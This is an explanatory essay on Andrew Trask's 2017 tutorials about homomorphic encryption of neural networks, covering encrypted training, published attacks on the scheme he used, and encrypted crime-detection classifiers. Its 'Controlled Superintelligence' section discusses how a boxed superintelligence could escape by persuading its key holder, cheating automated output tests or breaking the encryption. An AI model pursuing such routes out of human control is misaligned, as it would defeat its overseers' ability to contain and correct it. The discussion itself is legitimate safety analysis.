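# Andrew Trask's 2017 blog posts "Building Safe A.I." and "Safe Crime Detection"

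## Trask's blog in 2017 and the idea of encrypting the model

"Building Safe A.I." and "Safe Crime Detection" are two programming tutorials that Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, published in 2017 on his blog, "i am trask". Both combine neural networks, the technique behind most recent artificial intelligence, with homomorphic encryption, which lets someone calculate on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. In the first, posted on March 17, Trask trained a small network whose contents stay encrypted throughout, and suggested that a human with the secret key could control a superintelligence in this way. In the second, *Safe Crime Detection* (2017), posted on June 5, he proposed encrypted programs that would search people's data for signs of crime without putting innocent people under surveillance. The first post had reached readers outside cryptography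 by the end of March, when a blog entry titled *A method for "locking up" a computer super intelligence* (2017) linked to it as "interesting but technical".

Trask was working in industry when he wrote the posts. Manning's *Andrew W. Trask*, a publisher's biography, describes him as the founding member of the machine learning lab at Digital Reasoning, a company that analysed text and audio, and credits him with training a network of over 160 billion parameters, then the largest in the world. Udacity's *Deep Learning Nanodegree Foundation Program Student Handbook* also lists him among the instructors of an online course whose classroom, according to Udacity, opened on January 20, two months before the first post. The handbook already recommended his introductory book, *Grokking Deep Learning*, although Manning did not publish the finished version until January 2019. By October 2018, when O'Reilly's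 *Andrew Trask* (2018) introduced him to a conference audience, he was a doctoral student at Oxford and led OpenMined, the open-source project he had founded in 2017.

The posts follow a teaching method that Trask later described in an interview, Bhutani (2018), *Interview with Deep Learning Researcher and Leader of OpenMined*. He advised beginners to spend three or four full days on a blog post and to build it around a toy program with as few lines as possible and no library beyond NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work. Each of the 2017 posts pairs a working toy program of this kind with a much larger proposal.

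### How a neural network learns

A neural network turns a list of numbers into a prediction. A very simple spam filter, for example, counts how often the words "free" and "meeting" occur in an e-mail. It has one weight for each word, and these two weights hold everything it has learned. The filter multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, an e-mail that contains "free" twice and "meeting" once has a sum of 0.8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.69. The user can read this as a 69% probability of spam.

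Suppose a person has marked this e-mail as spam, so the right answer is 1. The prediction was too low by 0.31, which is the error signal. For each word, the training program multiplies this error by the word's count and by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result to the word's weight. The weights become 0.562 and −0.169, and the same e-mail now scores 0.72. Researchers call a correction like this, calculated from training examples, a gradient. Larger networks feed the outputs of many such units into further layers, and training them repeats this cycle of prediction, error and correction many millions of times.

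In the first post, Trask asked readers to remember that a network cannot learn without an error signal. He also pointed out that this procedure needs few kinds of operations. Apart from functions like the sigmoid, it uses only addition and multiplication, and the closely related subtraction and division, which makes it a candidate for homomorphic encryption.

### What homomorphic encryption adds

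Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable ciphertext. In public-key encryption, the user generates a public key, which anyone who has it can use to encrypt messages, and a secret key, which is needed to decrypt them. The cryptographer Craig Gentry compares the public key to an open padlock that its owner hands out freely. Anyone can lock a box with it, but only the owner can open the box again.

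With an ordinary encryption scheme, people have to decrypt data before they can do anything useful with it. A homomorphic scheme lets them compute on the data while it stays encrypted. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* compares this to a jeweller who distrusts her workers. She locks gold and diamonds in a transparent glovebox, and the workers assemble a ring through the gloves without being able to take anything out. Besides the procedures for generating keys, encrypting and decrypting, a homomorphic scheme has a fourth, which takes a function f and ciphertexts of the messages m₁, …, mₜ and produces a ciphertext that decrypts to f(m₁, …, mₜ). Running this procedure doesn't require the secret key.

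Gentry points out that the glovebox analogy understates the secrecy of encryption, because the workers can see the jewels. A good scheme adds fresh randomness to every encryption, so the same message has a great many possible ciphertexts and an onlooker cannot even tell whether two of them hold the same number.

Schemes differ in which functions f they can handle. The most limited schemes, such as the Paillier encryption Trask used in the second post, allow only addition. Anyone can use ciphertexts of a and b to make a ciphertext of a + b. Since multiplying a number by 3 is the same as adding three copies of it, these schemes also allow multiplication by a known number, but not multiplication of two ciphertexts. This is enough to compute the weighted sum in the spam filter, as long as either the word counts or the weights are readable.

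Other schemes allow both addition and multiplication, but only a limited number of times. Gentry gives an example simple enough to work by hand. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a single bit, the key holder chooses a small random number, even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds it to a large random multiple of p. To decrypt, the key holder finds the distance from the ciphertext to the nearest multiple of p and checks whether it is even or odd. If p is 1,001, then 7 × 1,001 + 5 = 7,012 is one encryption of 1, and the small number, 5, is called the noise.

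Multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies both the hidden bits and the noise. Two copies of 7,012 multiplied together have a noise of 25, and three copies have 125. Both are odd, so both products decrypt correctly to 1. With four copies the noise is 625, which is more than half of p. The product is now closer to a different multiple of p, 376 away. Because 376 is even, the product decrypts to 0, although 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 is 1. Addition also raises the noise, but more slowly. Cryptographers call a scheme "somewhat homomorphic" if noise limits the number of operations it can perform correctly. The scheme for vectors of whole numbers in Trask's first post is of this kind.

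A fully homomorphic scheme puts no limit on the length of a calculation. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that one might exist, but they could not find a secure one. Gentry (2009) constructed the first in a Stanford doctoral thesis, *A fully homomorphic encryption scheme*. The difficulty was that noise builds up in the ciphertext during a calculation. Decryption removes the noise but requires the secret key, which the worker must not have. Gentry therefore gave the worker the secret key in encrypted form. The worker uses it to carry out the decryption procedure as a homomorphic calculation, underneath a second layer of encryption. This step, which Gentry named bootstrapping, produces a new ciphertext of the same message with less noise, so the calculation can continue. In the jeweller's shop, the gloves stiffen after a minute of use, so the worker puts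 the first box inside a second one, which already contains the first one's key, and continues with the second pair of gloves.

It is also the main reason why fully homomorphic encryption was slow. In the basic construction, each addition or multiplication requires an entire decryption, which is itself a long series of encrypted additions and multiplications. The ciphertexts are also enormous. In the simple scheme above, Gentry's sample settings at a security level of 100 turn one bit of message into about ten billion bits of ciphertext. A program that searches a sorted list normally looks at only a few entries, but on encrypted data it has to process all of them, since skipping some would reveal that they did not matter. In March 2017 Trask judged most fully homomorphic schemes "not yet practical" and looked for something less flexible but faster.

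### Encrypting the data, or encrypting the model

Earlier work had mostly used these tools to protect the data. In *CryptoNets*, Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016) imagined a hospital or bank that wants predictions from a network on somebody else's server but may not share its records. The data owner encrypts each record before sending it. The server runs its network on the encrypted record and returns a prediction that it cannot read but the owner can decrypt. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the system reached 99% accuracy and made around 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC. In *Private AI*, Lauter (2021), a co-author of *CryptoNets*, called that work the first demonstration of neural-network predictions on homomorphically encrypted data.

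Trask mistakenly cited CryptoNets as an example of training on encrypted data. The method converts a network that is already trained and uses encryption only when that network makes predictions.

Running trained networks on encrypted data has become much faster since then. The Microsoft paper *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* cut the wait for an answer more than tenfold from earlier attempts, and reduced it to about 0.16 seconds with a network partly trained on another task. NYU's *Encryption breakthrough lays groundwork for privacy-preserving AI models* reports that a system called Orion has run an object-detection network with 139 million parameters under fully homomorphic encryption.

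In CryptoNets the server holds its network's weights unencrypted. Bost, Popa and colleagues had set a stricter goal a year earlier in *Machine Learning Classification over Encrypted Data* (2015). They wanted a patient to learn whether a hospital's model classifies her as at risk of a disease, while the hospital learns nothing about her and she learns nothing about the model beyond the answer. They observed that many common classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) can be built from three operations: multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and adding up the products, comparing two numbers, and finding the largest of several. For each operation they built a small protocol in which the two sides exchange encrypted messages, mostly under encryption schemes that allow only addition, and then combined these protocols into complete classifiers.

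On real medical and credit data, one classification took between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. The obvious alternative, general-purpose secure multi-party computation, lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. When Bost and colleagues tried such tools on a small classification problem, the tools ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes. On a simplified problem, they ran about 500 times slower than the specialised protocols did on the full one. The guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

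Trask's posts propose encrypting the network and leaving the data unencrypted. He described the first post as "doing the inverse" of the work on encrypted data. With this approach, the party with the data can run the model on its own machine, while the model's owner keeps the secret key.

The clearest short account of this arrangement is n1analytics' *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017), an August tutorial by the team behind a Python library for Paillier encryption, which credits Trask's blog as its inspiration. In the tutorial, Alice trains an unencrypted spam filter on 500 of her own e-mails, with a weight for each of 7,994 words. She then generates a pair of keys, encrypts every weight with the public key, and sends Bob the encrypted weights and the public key. For each of his e-mails, Bob multiplies the unencrypted word counts by the encrypted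 weights and adds up the products. He sends the sum, which is also encrypted, to Alice, who decrypts it and checks whether it is positive, meaning spam, or negative, meaning ordinary mail. The filter makes exactly as many errors on Bob's e-mails as it would without encryption. Bob's e-mails never leave his computer, and he never finds out which of them the filter marked as spam.

Here Alice is the model owner and Bob the data holder. The table sets their arrangement beside that of CryptoNets.

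| | Encrypted data (CryptoNets) | Encrypted model (Trask's posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the secret key | The data holder | The model owner |
| Who runs the model | The server that hosts it | The data holder |
| Who can read the data | The data holder | The data holder |
| Who can read the weights | The server that hosts the model | The model owner |
| Who can read the outputs | The data holder | The model owner |

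The data holder can read the data in both columns, so the reversal takes no privacy away at the start. The change is in the last row, which concerns who can read the answer. In CryptoNets, a person sends in a record and gets an answer about it, but under Trask's arrangement the answer belongs to someone else and the person whose data produced it cannot read it. "Safe Crime Detection" applies this arrangement to surveillance, with the authorities as model owner. "Building Safe A.I." goes further by keeping the weights and the error signal encrypted during training as well.

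## "Building Safe A.I." and control by a secret key

"Building Safe A.I." begins with the fear that very powerful AI might harm humanity, which Trask illustrates with Stephen Hawking's call for a world government to control the technology. Trask wanted a system that could learn without limit while a human with a key controlled how anyone used what it learned. The post's far more modest program trains two small networks on unencrypted data while keeping their weights encrypted. To write it, Trask needed an encryption scheme simple enough for a tutorial and a way to calculate the sigmoid using only addition and multiplication.

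### The encryption scheme

Trask thought the YASHE or FV encryption scheme would probably suit the job best. To keep the tutorial easy to follow, he chose a third, which he called "slightly less advanced (and possibly less secure)". It comes from *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications* (Zhou and Wornell, 2014). Most homomorphic schemes then encrypted one bit at a time, so multiplying two eight-bit numbers took hundreds of encrypted operations. Zhou and Wornell's scheme encrypts a whole list of integers at once and supports only a few operations: adding two lists, multiplying a list by a matrix (a grid of numbers), and taking weighted products of two lists.

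In the simplified form that Trask presents, the secret key is a matrix S, the message is a list x, and the ciphertext is a list c that satisfies

Sc = wx + e

Here w is a fixed scaling number and e, the noise, is a list of small random numbers. To decrypt, the key holder multiplies c by S, divides the result by w and rounds to the nearest whole numbers, which removes the noise. Zhou and Wornell's original also works modulo a large number q, keeping only remainders after division by q.

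Suppose the rows of S are (2, 1) and (1, 1), w is 16, the message is (3, 5) and the noise is (1, 2). Then wx + e is (49, 82), and the ciphertext must satisfy 2c₁ + c₂ = 49 and c₁ + c₂ = 82, so c = (−33, 115), which looks nothing like the message. The key holder multiplies c by S to get (49, 82) again, divides by 16 to get (3.06, 5.13), and rounds to (3, 5).

A second ciphertext, (−15, 48), encrypts (1, 2) with noise (2, 1). Anyone can add the two ciphertexts without the key to get (−48, 163). Multiplying this by S gives (67, 115), and dividing by 16 gives (4.19, 7.19), which rounds to (4, 7), the correct sum of the messages. The noise also adds up, to (3, 3). Once either noise value reaches 8, half of w, the rounding can fail.

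The scheme creates its public key with a technique called key switching. If S is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, the ciphertext is the message multiplied by w plus a little noise, and is still readable. Zhou and Wornell publish a matrix M that converts such ciphertexts into ciphertexts under a random secret key. Key switching also shortens the very long ciphertexts produced by multiplying two encrypted lists.

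The scheme handles only whole numbers, so Trask scaled decimals up. With a factor of 1,000, the numbers 0.2 and 0.5 become 200 and 500. Their product is 100,000, and dividing by 1,000 twice gives 0.1.

### Training with encrypted weights

The sigmoid contains an exponential and a division by an encrypted number, and the scheme supports neither. Trask replaced it with the first four terms of its Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a function by a polynomial:

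1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480

At x = 1 the polynomial gives 0.731, which matches the sigmoid to three decimal places. At x = 4 it gives 2.3, although the true value is 0.98 and the sigmoid never exceeds 1. Extra terms would not help there, because the series converges only when x is between −π and π. Trask wrote that the approximation stays very close over a relatively large range, but training with it is reliable only while the weighted sums remain small. Later systems choose their polynomials differently. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the range of values a language model produces on sample text and fitted polynomials to that range plus a safety margin.

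Trask first demonstrates a network that learns XOR, a standard toy problem in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The inputs are unencrypted, but the weights, predictions and error signal are all encrypted.

The second network sorts IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. It has eight hidden units, which reduce each review to eight intermediate numbers before the network makes a prediction. A word is either present in a review or absent, so for the first layer the program only adds the encrypted weights of the words that occur, while in later steps it multiplies ciphertexts. The log in the post shows 65.3% of predictions correct after 101 reviews and 75.6% after 1,042, at about two reviews a second. The log ends 4% of the way through the training set, and at that speed one full pass would have taken more than three hours.

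The 75.6% is a running score on the training reviews, and the log includes no score on a separate test set. The network predicted each review's label before learning from it, so the rising score is evidence of learning. The score is somewhat inflated, though, because the program had already used the labels of all the training reviews to choose which words to count. The program decrypts each prediction to compute the score. A data holder without the secret key could not do this, and so could not tell whether the training was working.

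### Attacks on the scheme

Cryptographers had published attacks on Zhou and Wornell's scheme before Trask used it. In *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (2016), Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay described three attacks and tested them on their own implementation.

One attack exploits the lack of fresh randomness in the encryption step. If someone sends the same message to enough people, each with a different public key, an eavesdropper can treat the ciphertexts as linear equations and solve for the message. A company that sent one network to many users under different keys would run this risk.

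In another attack, Bogos and colleagues recovered the entire secret key by choosing ciphertexts and having the key holder decrypt them. The attacker submits a list of zeros with a single w in the right place, and the decryption is one column of the secret part of the key. In Trask's key-switching code that part has only one column, so one decryption would be enough to recover the key. The remaining attack works out a message from encryptions of that message plus various numbers the attacker has chosen.

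Trask's code is less secure than the scheme it is based on. The secrecy of the key depends on noise that the user mixes into the public key. The key-switching function in the post draws each noise value between 0 and 1 and then cuts off the decimals, so the noise is always 0. Anyone with the public key can calculate the secret key from it by subtraction and division.

These faults affect the demonstration more than the proposal, since Trask stressed that his idea would work with any scheme that supports addition and multiplication. But a secure scheme would have made the training much harder. Each weight update is another calculation on ciphertexts, so the noise would keep growing, and a long training run would need something like Gentry's bootstrapping to reduce it repeatedly.

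### Encrypted networks since 2017

Researchers can now do this for small networks. According to *ReBoot* (2025), earlier work on encrypted training mostly dealt with simpler models or the final layer of a larger network. *ReBoot* introduced a method for training networks with several layers without needing the key holder's help during training.

Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network of fewer than 7,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. The weights, training images and labels all stayed encrypted, which is stricter than Trask's arrangement. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 2,967 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 16 images a second. The network classified 90.35% of test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for an identical network trained without encryption. Much of the speed comes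 from the hardware. In a shorter comparison, the same 100 updates took 14,268 seconds on an ordinary processor and 293 seconds on the graphics processor, with identical results.

Running an already trained network under encryption is easier than training one, and the models are far larger. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2023), which ran an object-detection network with 139 million parameters, automates much of the work by translating networks written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, into encrypted programs. In 2026 several groups ran Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, under encryption. Fan and colleagues processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 366 seconds on one graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method and different hardware, took 85 seconds on one processor and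 21.6 seconds on eight. An unencrypted model takes well under a second.

These times cover only reading the prompt. Writing a reply is much slower if the server has to choose each new token without being able to read it. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, did this with GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from 2019. The prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each new token then took another 544 seconds.

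These speeds also don't carry over directly to Trask's proposal. In Fan and colleagues' system, the prompt is secret and the server can read all the weights, so most of the work is multiplying ciphertexts by known numbers, which takes relatively little computation. With encrypted weights, only the first layer is that simple, because its outputs are ciphertexts and every later layer has to multiply them by weights that are also ciphertexts.

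### Protection against theft

The more modest of Trask's two claims about encrypted models is that companies could train them on other people's computers without having them stolen. He describes a company that partly trains a network in the normal way, encrypts it, and sends it with the public key to party A, who trains it further on private data. The company then decrypts the returned network, encrypts it again under a new key, and sends it to party B. Neither party can use the network or tell that the other received the same one. Trask concludes that the company would keep control of its network and each party would keep control of its data.

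Encrypting the model instead of the data lets each person keep their data unencrypted at home. Trask pointed out that if several people encrypt their data under different keys, a company cannot simply train one network on all of it.

If the encryption scheme is secure, a thief who breaks into party A's computer finds only ciphertexts, although the size and structure of the network remain visible. This protects the company as long as it keeps the key safe and the weights encrypted. Trask noted that the owner could decrypt the finished network to make it run faster, but a thief could then copy it like any other file.

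The parties are less protected than the company, because the company can compare the weights it sends out with those it gets back. Take the spam filter from the previous section, with weights of 0.5 for "free" and −0.2 for "meeting". Party A trains it on a single e-mail and returns weights of 0.562 and −0.169. The company decrypts them and subtracts the old values to get changes of 0.062 and 0.031. Both changes are positive, so party A marked the e-mail as spam. The first is twice the second, so "free" occurred twice as often as "meeting". If the company also knows the step size, it can calculate the exact counts, two and one.

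After a longer training session, the company sees only the sum of many such corrections, which is harder to separate into individual ones. But it can still easily tell that some words appeared in party A's texts, because Trask's sentiment program changes a word's first-layer weights only if the word occurs in a review. If the texts are a diary or a medical file, a list of those words alone could be a serious disclosure.

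A few months after Trask's post, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, described the same danger in a system where many participants jointly train one network through a central server. A curious server operator who follows the rules may still learn about the participants' data from what they send. They proposed encrypting these contributions so that the server could combine them without revealing them to the operator, who does not have the key. In Trask's plan, the party that receives the updated weights can also decrypt them, so encryption cannot hide anything from it. Mihara also acknowledges that encrypted training gives no protection against what someone can infer from a model they are entitled to decrypt.

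### "Controlled Superintelligence"

The post's list of applications ends with a larger promise, which Trask called "Controlled Superintelligence". He wrote that no matter how intelligent the network became, without the secret key "all it can do is predict jibberish". A human could unlock the whole AI or only individual predictions, which Trask considered safer.

This works only if an AI can reach superintelligence while its weights stay encrypted. Its outputs must be its only means of affecting the world, and they must be harmless until someone decrypts them. The AI must be unable to get the key, whether by breaking the encryption or by persuading someone to hand it over. The person with the key must also be able to judge which outputs are safe to read.

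Trask added that, from the AI's own perspective, "the entire outside world is also homomorphically encrypted". This is a mistake, because encrypting the model hides it from outsiders without hiding the world from it. With homomorphic encryption, a calculation on ciphertexts gives the same result, once decrypted, as the ordinary calculation would have. A network with encrypted weights therefore processes its data just as an unencrypted one does. Trask's own demonstration network, for example, learned to tell good reviews from bad ones.

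In an online discussion of the post, one reader defended it by arguing that an AI that cannot read its sensors without the key could not know whether an action served its goals. This defence makes the same mistake. The owner could keep the AI ignorant by giving it no data, or data encrypted under an unrelated key, but then the AI would have nothing to learn from.

Outputs are meaningless to everyone without the key, which is strong protection as long as nobody decrypts anything. But an AI whose outputs are never decrypted is useless, since a cure for cancer helps no one until a human can read it. The decrypted text is the same text that an unencrypted AI would have written, so two of the readers' objections become serious once the key is used. One was that a superintelligence could persuade the key holder to release it, or escape by some unforeseen, indirect route. The AI cannot persuade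 anyone while all its outputs stay encrypted, but it could try to in any answer the key holder reads.

The other objection was that the danger comes from an AI pursuing something other than what people want, and encryption does not improve its goals. A key holder who asks for a medicine and decrypts a recipe still has to find out whether the recipe does what it should.

Another reader thought that the scheme might work for an AI with no social skills, as long as it could not break the encryption and nobody gave it the key unasked. That is reasonable, but most of the safety would then come from the AI's inability to persuade people. Someone would have to make sure that a system far more intelligent than humans in other respects had not learned to do so. Another replied that the post is about protecting an AI from theft and tampering, and does not try to solve the control problem. This describes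 the part of the proposal that best withstands criticism, although Trask's introduction plainly presents the method as a possible answer to dangerous AI.

Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, had proposed a more careful version in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). It involved running a dangerous AI under fully homomorphic encryption, testing its output automatically while it was still encrypted, and decrypting the output only if it passed. This removes the human judge whom the AI might persuade, but it requires a test that a superintelligence cannot cheat. Such tests exist for some problems, such as checking a mathematical proof, but nobody has one for deciding whether another AI is safe, which was Christiano's main example.

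An AI breaking the encryption itself is a less remote possibility than it was in 2017. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for everyday data. Neither result breaks a homomorphic scheme, but both show that AI systems can find weaknesses that human experts have missed. A box for a superintelligence would therefore need encryption that a superintelligence cannot break.

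The extra computation is another obstacle. *FHE Can't Save Us*, an essay on boxes like Christiano's, estimates that full encryption multiplies the necessary computation by 1,000 to 1,000,000, and argues that no company in a competitive industry would accept even a tenfold increase. A commenter on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, apparently Christiano himself, also considers a tenfold increase too much. The commenter expects companies' wide deployment of AI systems to cause trouble long before an AI used only in such a restricted way could transform the world.

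Even a box that worked would leave one party in charge of the key. *FHE Can't Save Us* warns that this party could decide whether and when to release a superintelligence, and that such concentrated power might be as dangerous as an AI with the wrong goals. The essay suggests dividing the key among several countries or institutions, so that a minimum number of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt anything. It estimates that also sharing the work, so that no single party could see all of the computation, would raise the computational overhead by another factor of about a hundred.

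## "Safe Crime Detection" and surveillance by encrypted classifiers

In "Safe Crime Detection", a government holds the secret key. Trask argued that much of the trade-off between privacy and security comes from the limits of technology, whereas debates about surveillance usually assume that a state can protect people better only by reading more of their messages. Police who want to know whether someone is planning an attack have to read that person's messages, and they learn a great deal else. With an encrypted classifier, they could in principle learn only whether the person is planning an attack. Trask's prototype was an encrypted spam filter, with spam standing in for crime.

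Other researchers had already tried to use cryptography in this way. *Revolutionary software makes catching terrorists online more targeted than ever before* (Abraham, 2006) reported on a method by Rafail Ostrovsky and William Skeith of UCLA for narrowing internet communications down to those that might concern terrorism. *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* (Benton Institute, 2014) summarised a later proposal by the Yale computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum.

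*Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes the case behind the Yale proposal. In 2010 the FBI was looking for a group that had robbed banks in three cities. It obtained records from the mobile phone towers near the banks and searched for numbers that appeared on all three lists. The search led to a suspect, but it also gave the FBI data on 149,999 people. Under the Yale protocol, the records would stay encrypted and the FBI would see only the numbers common to all three lists.

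That search starts from a known crime and an exact rule for finding suspects. Trask's classifier would have the harder task of recognising signs of crimes that nobody has reported.

### How the scheme works

The scheme works like the spam filter that Alice sends to Bob in the n1analytics tutorial, with the authority as Alice and each person's phone as Bob. The authority trains its classifier on examples of criminal and innocent messages, and the phone sends back an encrypted score for each message. If the decrypted score is high, the authority can ask a judge for a warrant to read the message.

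Running an encrypted classifier is much easier than the encrypted training in "Building Safe A.I.". The weights never change after the authority encrypts them, and the authority can apply the sigmoid after decryption, so Paillier encryption is enough for a single-layer classifier.

In Paillier encryption, the public key is a number n, the product of two large primes that only the key holder knows. To encrypt a message m, a whole number from 0 to n − 1, the sender picks a random number r that shares no factor with n and calculates

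c = (1 + mn) × rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means keeping only the remainder after division by n². Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so n is 15 and n² is 225. To encrypt 2 with r = 2, the sender multiplies 31 by 2¹⁵ and keeps the remainder, 158. Encrypting 3 with r = 4 gives 154.

Multiplying the ciphertexts adds the messages. The product of 158 and 154 is 24,332, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 225, and 32 decrypts to 5. This works because (1 + 2 × 15) × (1 + 3 × 15) equals 1 + 5 × 15 plus a multiple of 225, which does not affect the remainder. The random factors multiply to give a new one, 8¹⁵.

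To decrypt, the key holder uses the primes to find a secret exponent, which here is 4, the smallest number divisible by both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1. Raising 158 to the fourth power removes the random factor and leaves a remainder of 121, which is 1 + 8 × 15. The 8 is four times the message, so the message is 2. For larger messages, four times the message can exceed 15, and the key holder needs an extra step to recover the message from the remainder after division by 15. Anyone who can factor n into its primes can also decrypt, but factoring is impractical when n has many hundreds of digits.

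Suppose a phone has the encrypted weights 158 and 154, which are encryptions of 2 and 3, and must score a message that contains the first word three times and the second word once. The phone multiplies three copies of 158 together to get 62, an encryption of 6. It then multiplies 62 by 154 to get 98, which decrypts to the correct score, 9.

If the phone sent 98 unchanged, the authority could guess a message, repeat the calculation with the ciphertexts it put on the phone, and check whether it also gets 98. To prevent this, the phone multiplies 98 by a fresh encryption of 0, such as 118. The result is 89, which still decrypts to 9 but no longer matches the authority's calculation.

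### Two later versions

The spam filter tutorial by n1analytics, published two months after Trask's post, runs this protocol on e-mails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Its 1,024-bit keys, for which n has about 308 digits, are long enough for a demonstration but short by current standards.

The tutorial's test is easier than a real deployment would be. Its program pools and shuffles all the e-mails, then divides them between Alice, who trains the filter, and Bob, who runs it. Alice so trains on the same mixture of mail that Bob receives, whereas a police force would have to train on old cases and apply the result to strangers. The program also builds its word list from both people's e-mails. In practice, Alice would have to send Bob a word list, which would reveal the words the filter uses, though not how much each one counts.

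*Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption* (2020), by Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues, cites Trask's post and replaces its spam example with terrorism. It describes a government agency, called Big Brother, that puts an encrypted classifier on the phone of a citizen named Winston Smith, who cannot switch it off. If the decrypted score passes a threshold, the agency treats it as probable cause for a warrant. The researchers compare this to a metal detector, which lets airport staff search a few passengers instead of everyone. Encrypted weights would also make it hard for criminals to learn which words to avoid, just as they cannot practise against an airport's detector at home.

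They trained the classifier to separate tweets supporting the Islamic State from other tweets about it. It classified 93.0% of messages correctly with 1,000 word features and 95.5% with 7,000, but adding more did not help. Encrypting and running the classifier took longer with more features. They also compared Paillier encryption with FV, one of the schemes Trask had considered for his first post. Memory use with FV rose from 400 megabytes to 20 gigabytes as they made the ciphertexts larger. Paillier needed few enough resources for them to use 44,000 features, compared with 1,000 in most of the FV tests.

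These results suggest that the cryptography is practical for a simple classifier. They are weaker evidence that such a classifier could find terrorists. The supporters' tweets came from little more than a hundred accounts, so the classifier may have learned some of those accounts' writing habits. Supporting a terrorist group online is also different from planning an attack, and real plots are so rare that an authority would have few examples to train on.

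Encrypted surveillance can also protect the camera's operator rather than the people being filmed. *Privacy-centric digital surveillance through homomorphic encryption and deep learning* (Unruh, Przetakiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects people in encrypted video, in real time if the model is small. The operator has the secret key, as the data owner does in CryptoNets, so the footage is hidden from the server but not from the operator.

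### The sniffer dog

The usual argument for surveillance of this kind compares it to a sniffer dog. In a talk at an effective altruism conference, Ben Garfinkel (2018) imagined a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without tools, the officer can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it closed and learn nothing. A dog that barks only at bombs gives the officer the one relevant fact. Garfinkel wanted to reduce this trade-off between privacy and security because technologies such as synthetic biology might one day let small groups kill very large numbers of people, and society might then need far more effective surveillance.

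Garfinkel's talk does not mention Trask, although he later said that conversations with Trask had helped his thinking about privacy. The Effective Altruism Forum has listed both the talk and "Safe Crime Detection" as further reading on surveillance.

Roxanne Heston's 2019 column for a Georgetown University security review, *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance*, cites Trask for the general idea and Garfinkel for the dog analogy. Heston's version works differently from Trask's. Companies would supply the data and governments the methods, and a jointly owned facility would produce a list of suspects. Heston thought this use could be "incontrovertibly good", but warned that a biased or inaccurate algorithm would do harm, and that separating the data from the algorithm would make its faults harder to see.

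Garfinkel also pointed out that the bag's owner can see that the police are using a dog and can hear whether it barks, so an officer cannot easily lie about the result. An encrypted classifier lacks this advantage, because the person being searched cannot tell what it is meant to detect or whether it has detected anything. Garfinkel described a second trade-off, between security and police accountability, and Trask's scheme worsens it in order to improve the first.

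### False alarms

Garfinkel's dog protects privacy completely only if it never makes a mistake. The same is true of the classifier, and encryption does not make it more accurate. Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are planning attacks, and a classifier detects 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 of the planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people would be planning an attack.

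The police then have to choose between investigating 100,000 innocent people and ignoring most of the alarms. A one-in-a-thousand chance is also a very weak reason for a warrant, so it is hard to treat a high score as probable cause in the way Bowditch and colleagues suggest. For even half of the flagged people to be planners, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. The authority can get closer to this rate by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more planners.

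The problem grows if the phone scores each message separately. If each innocent message has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, and the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 innocent messages has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. In reality the errors would be concentrated among people whose ordinary messages resemble the training examples, such as journalists who write about terrorism or people with relatives in a war zone.

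Whether this is still an improvement depends on the alternative. If a state already reads everyone's messages, it would read those of 99% fewer innocent people. But a state that reads only a small number of people's messages, based on specific suspicions, would start checking everyone's and would investigate 100,000 people without good reason.

Garfinkel argues that software at least makes the error rate easier to discuss, since people can measure how often a program is wrong but rarely know this about an individual police officer. That is an advantage, but the error rate would be difficult to measure on live messages, because investigators would discover false alarms when they followed them up but would seldom learn about the planners the classifier missed.

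### Checking an encrypted model

The discussion so far has assumed that the authority is honest about what the classifier detects. The people being monitored cannot check this, because the secrecy that prevents criminals from evading the classifier also hides its purpose from citizens. A model that detects bomb plots and a model that detects support for an opposition party look the same once encrypted, and the authority could replace one with the other in a routine update.

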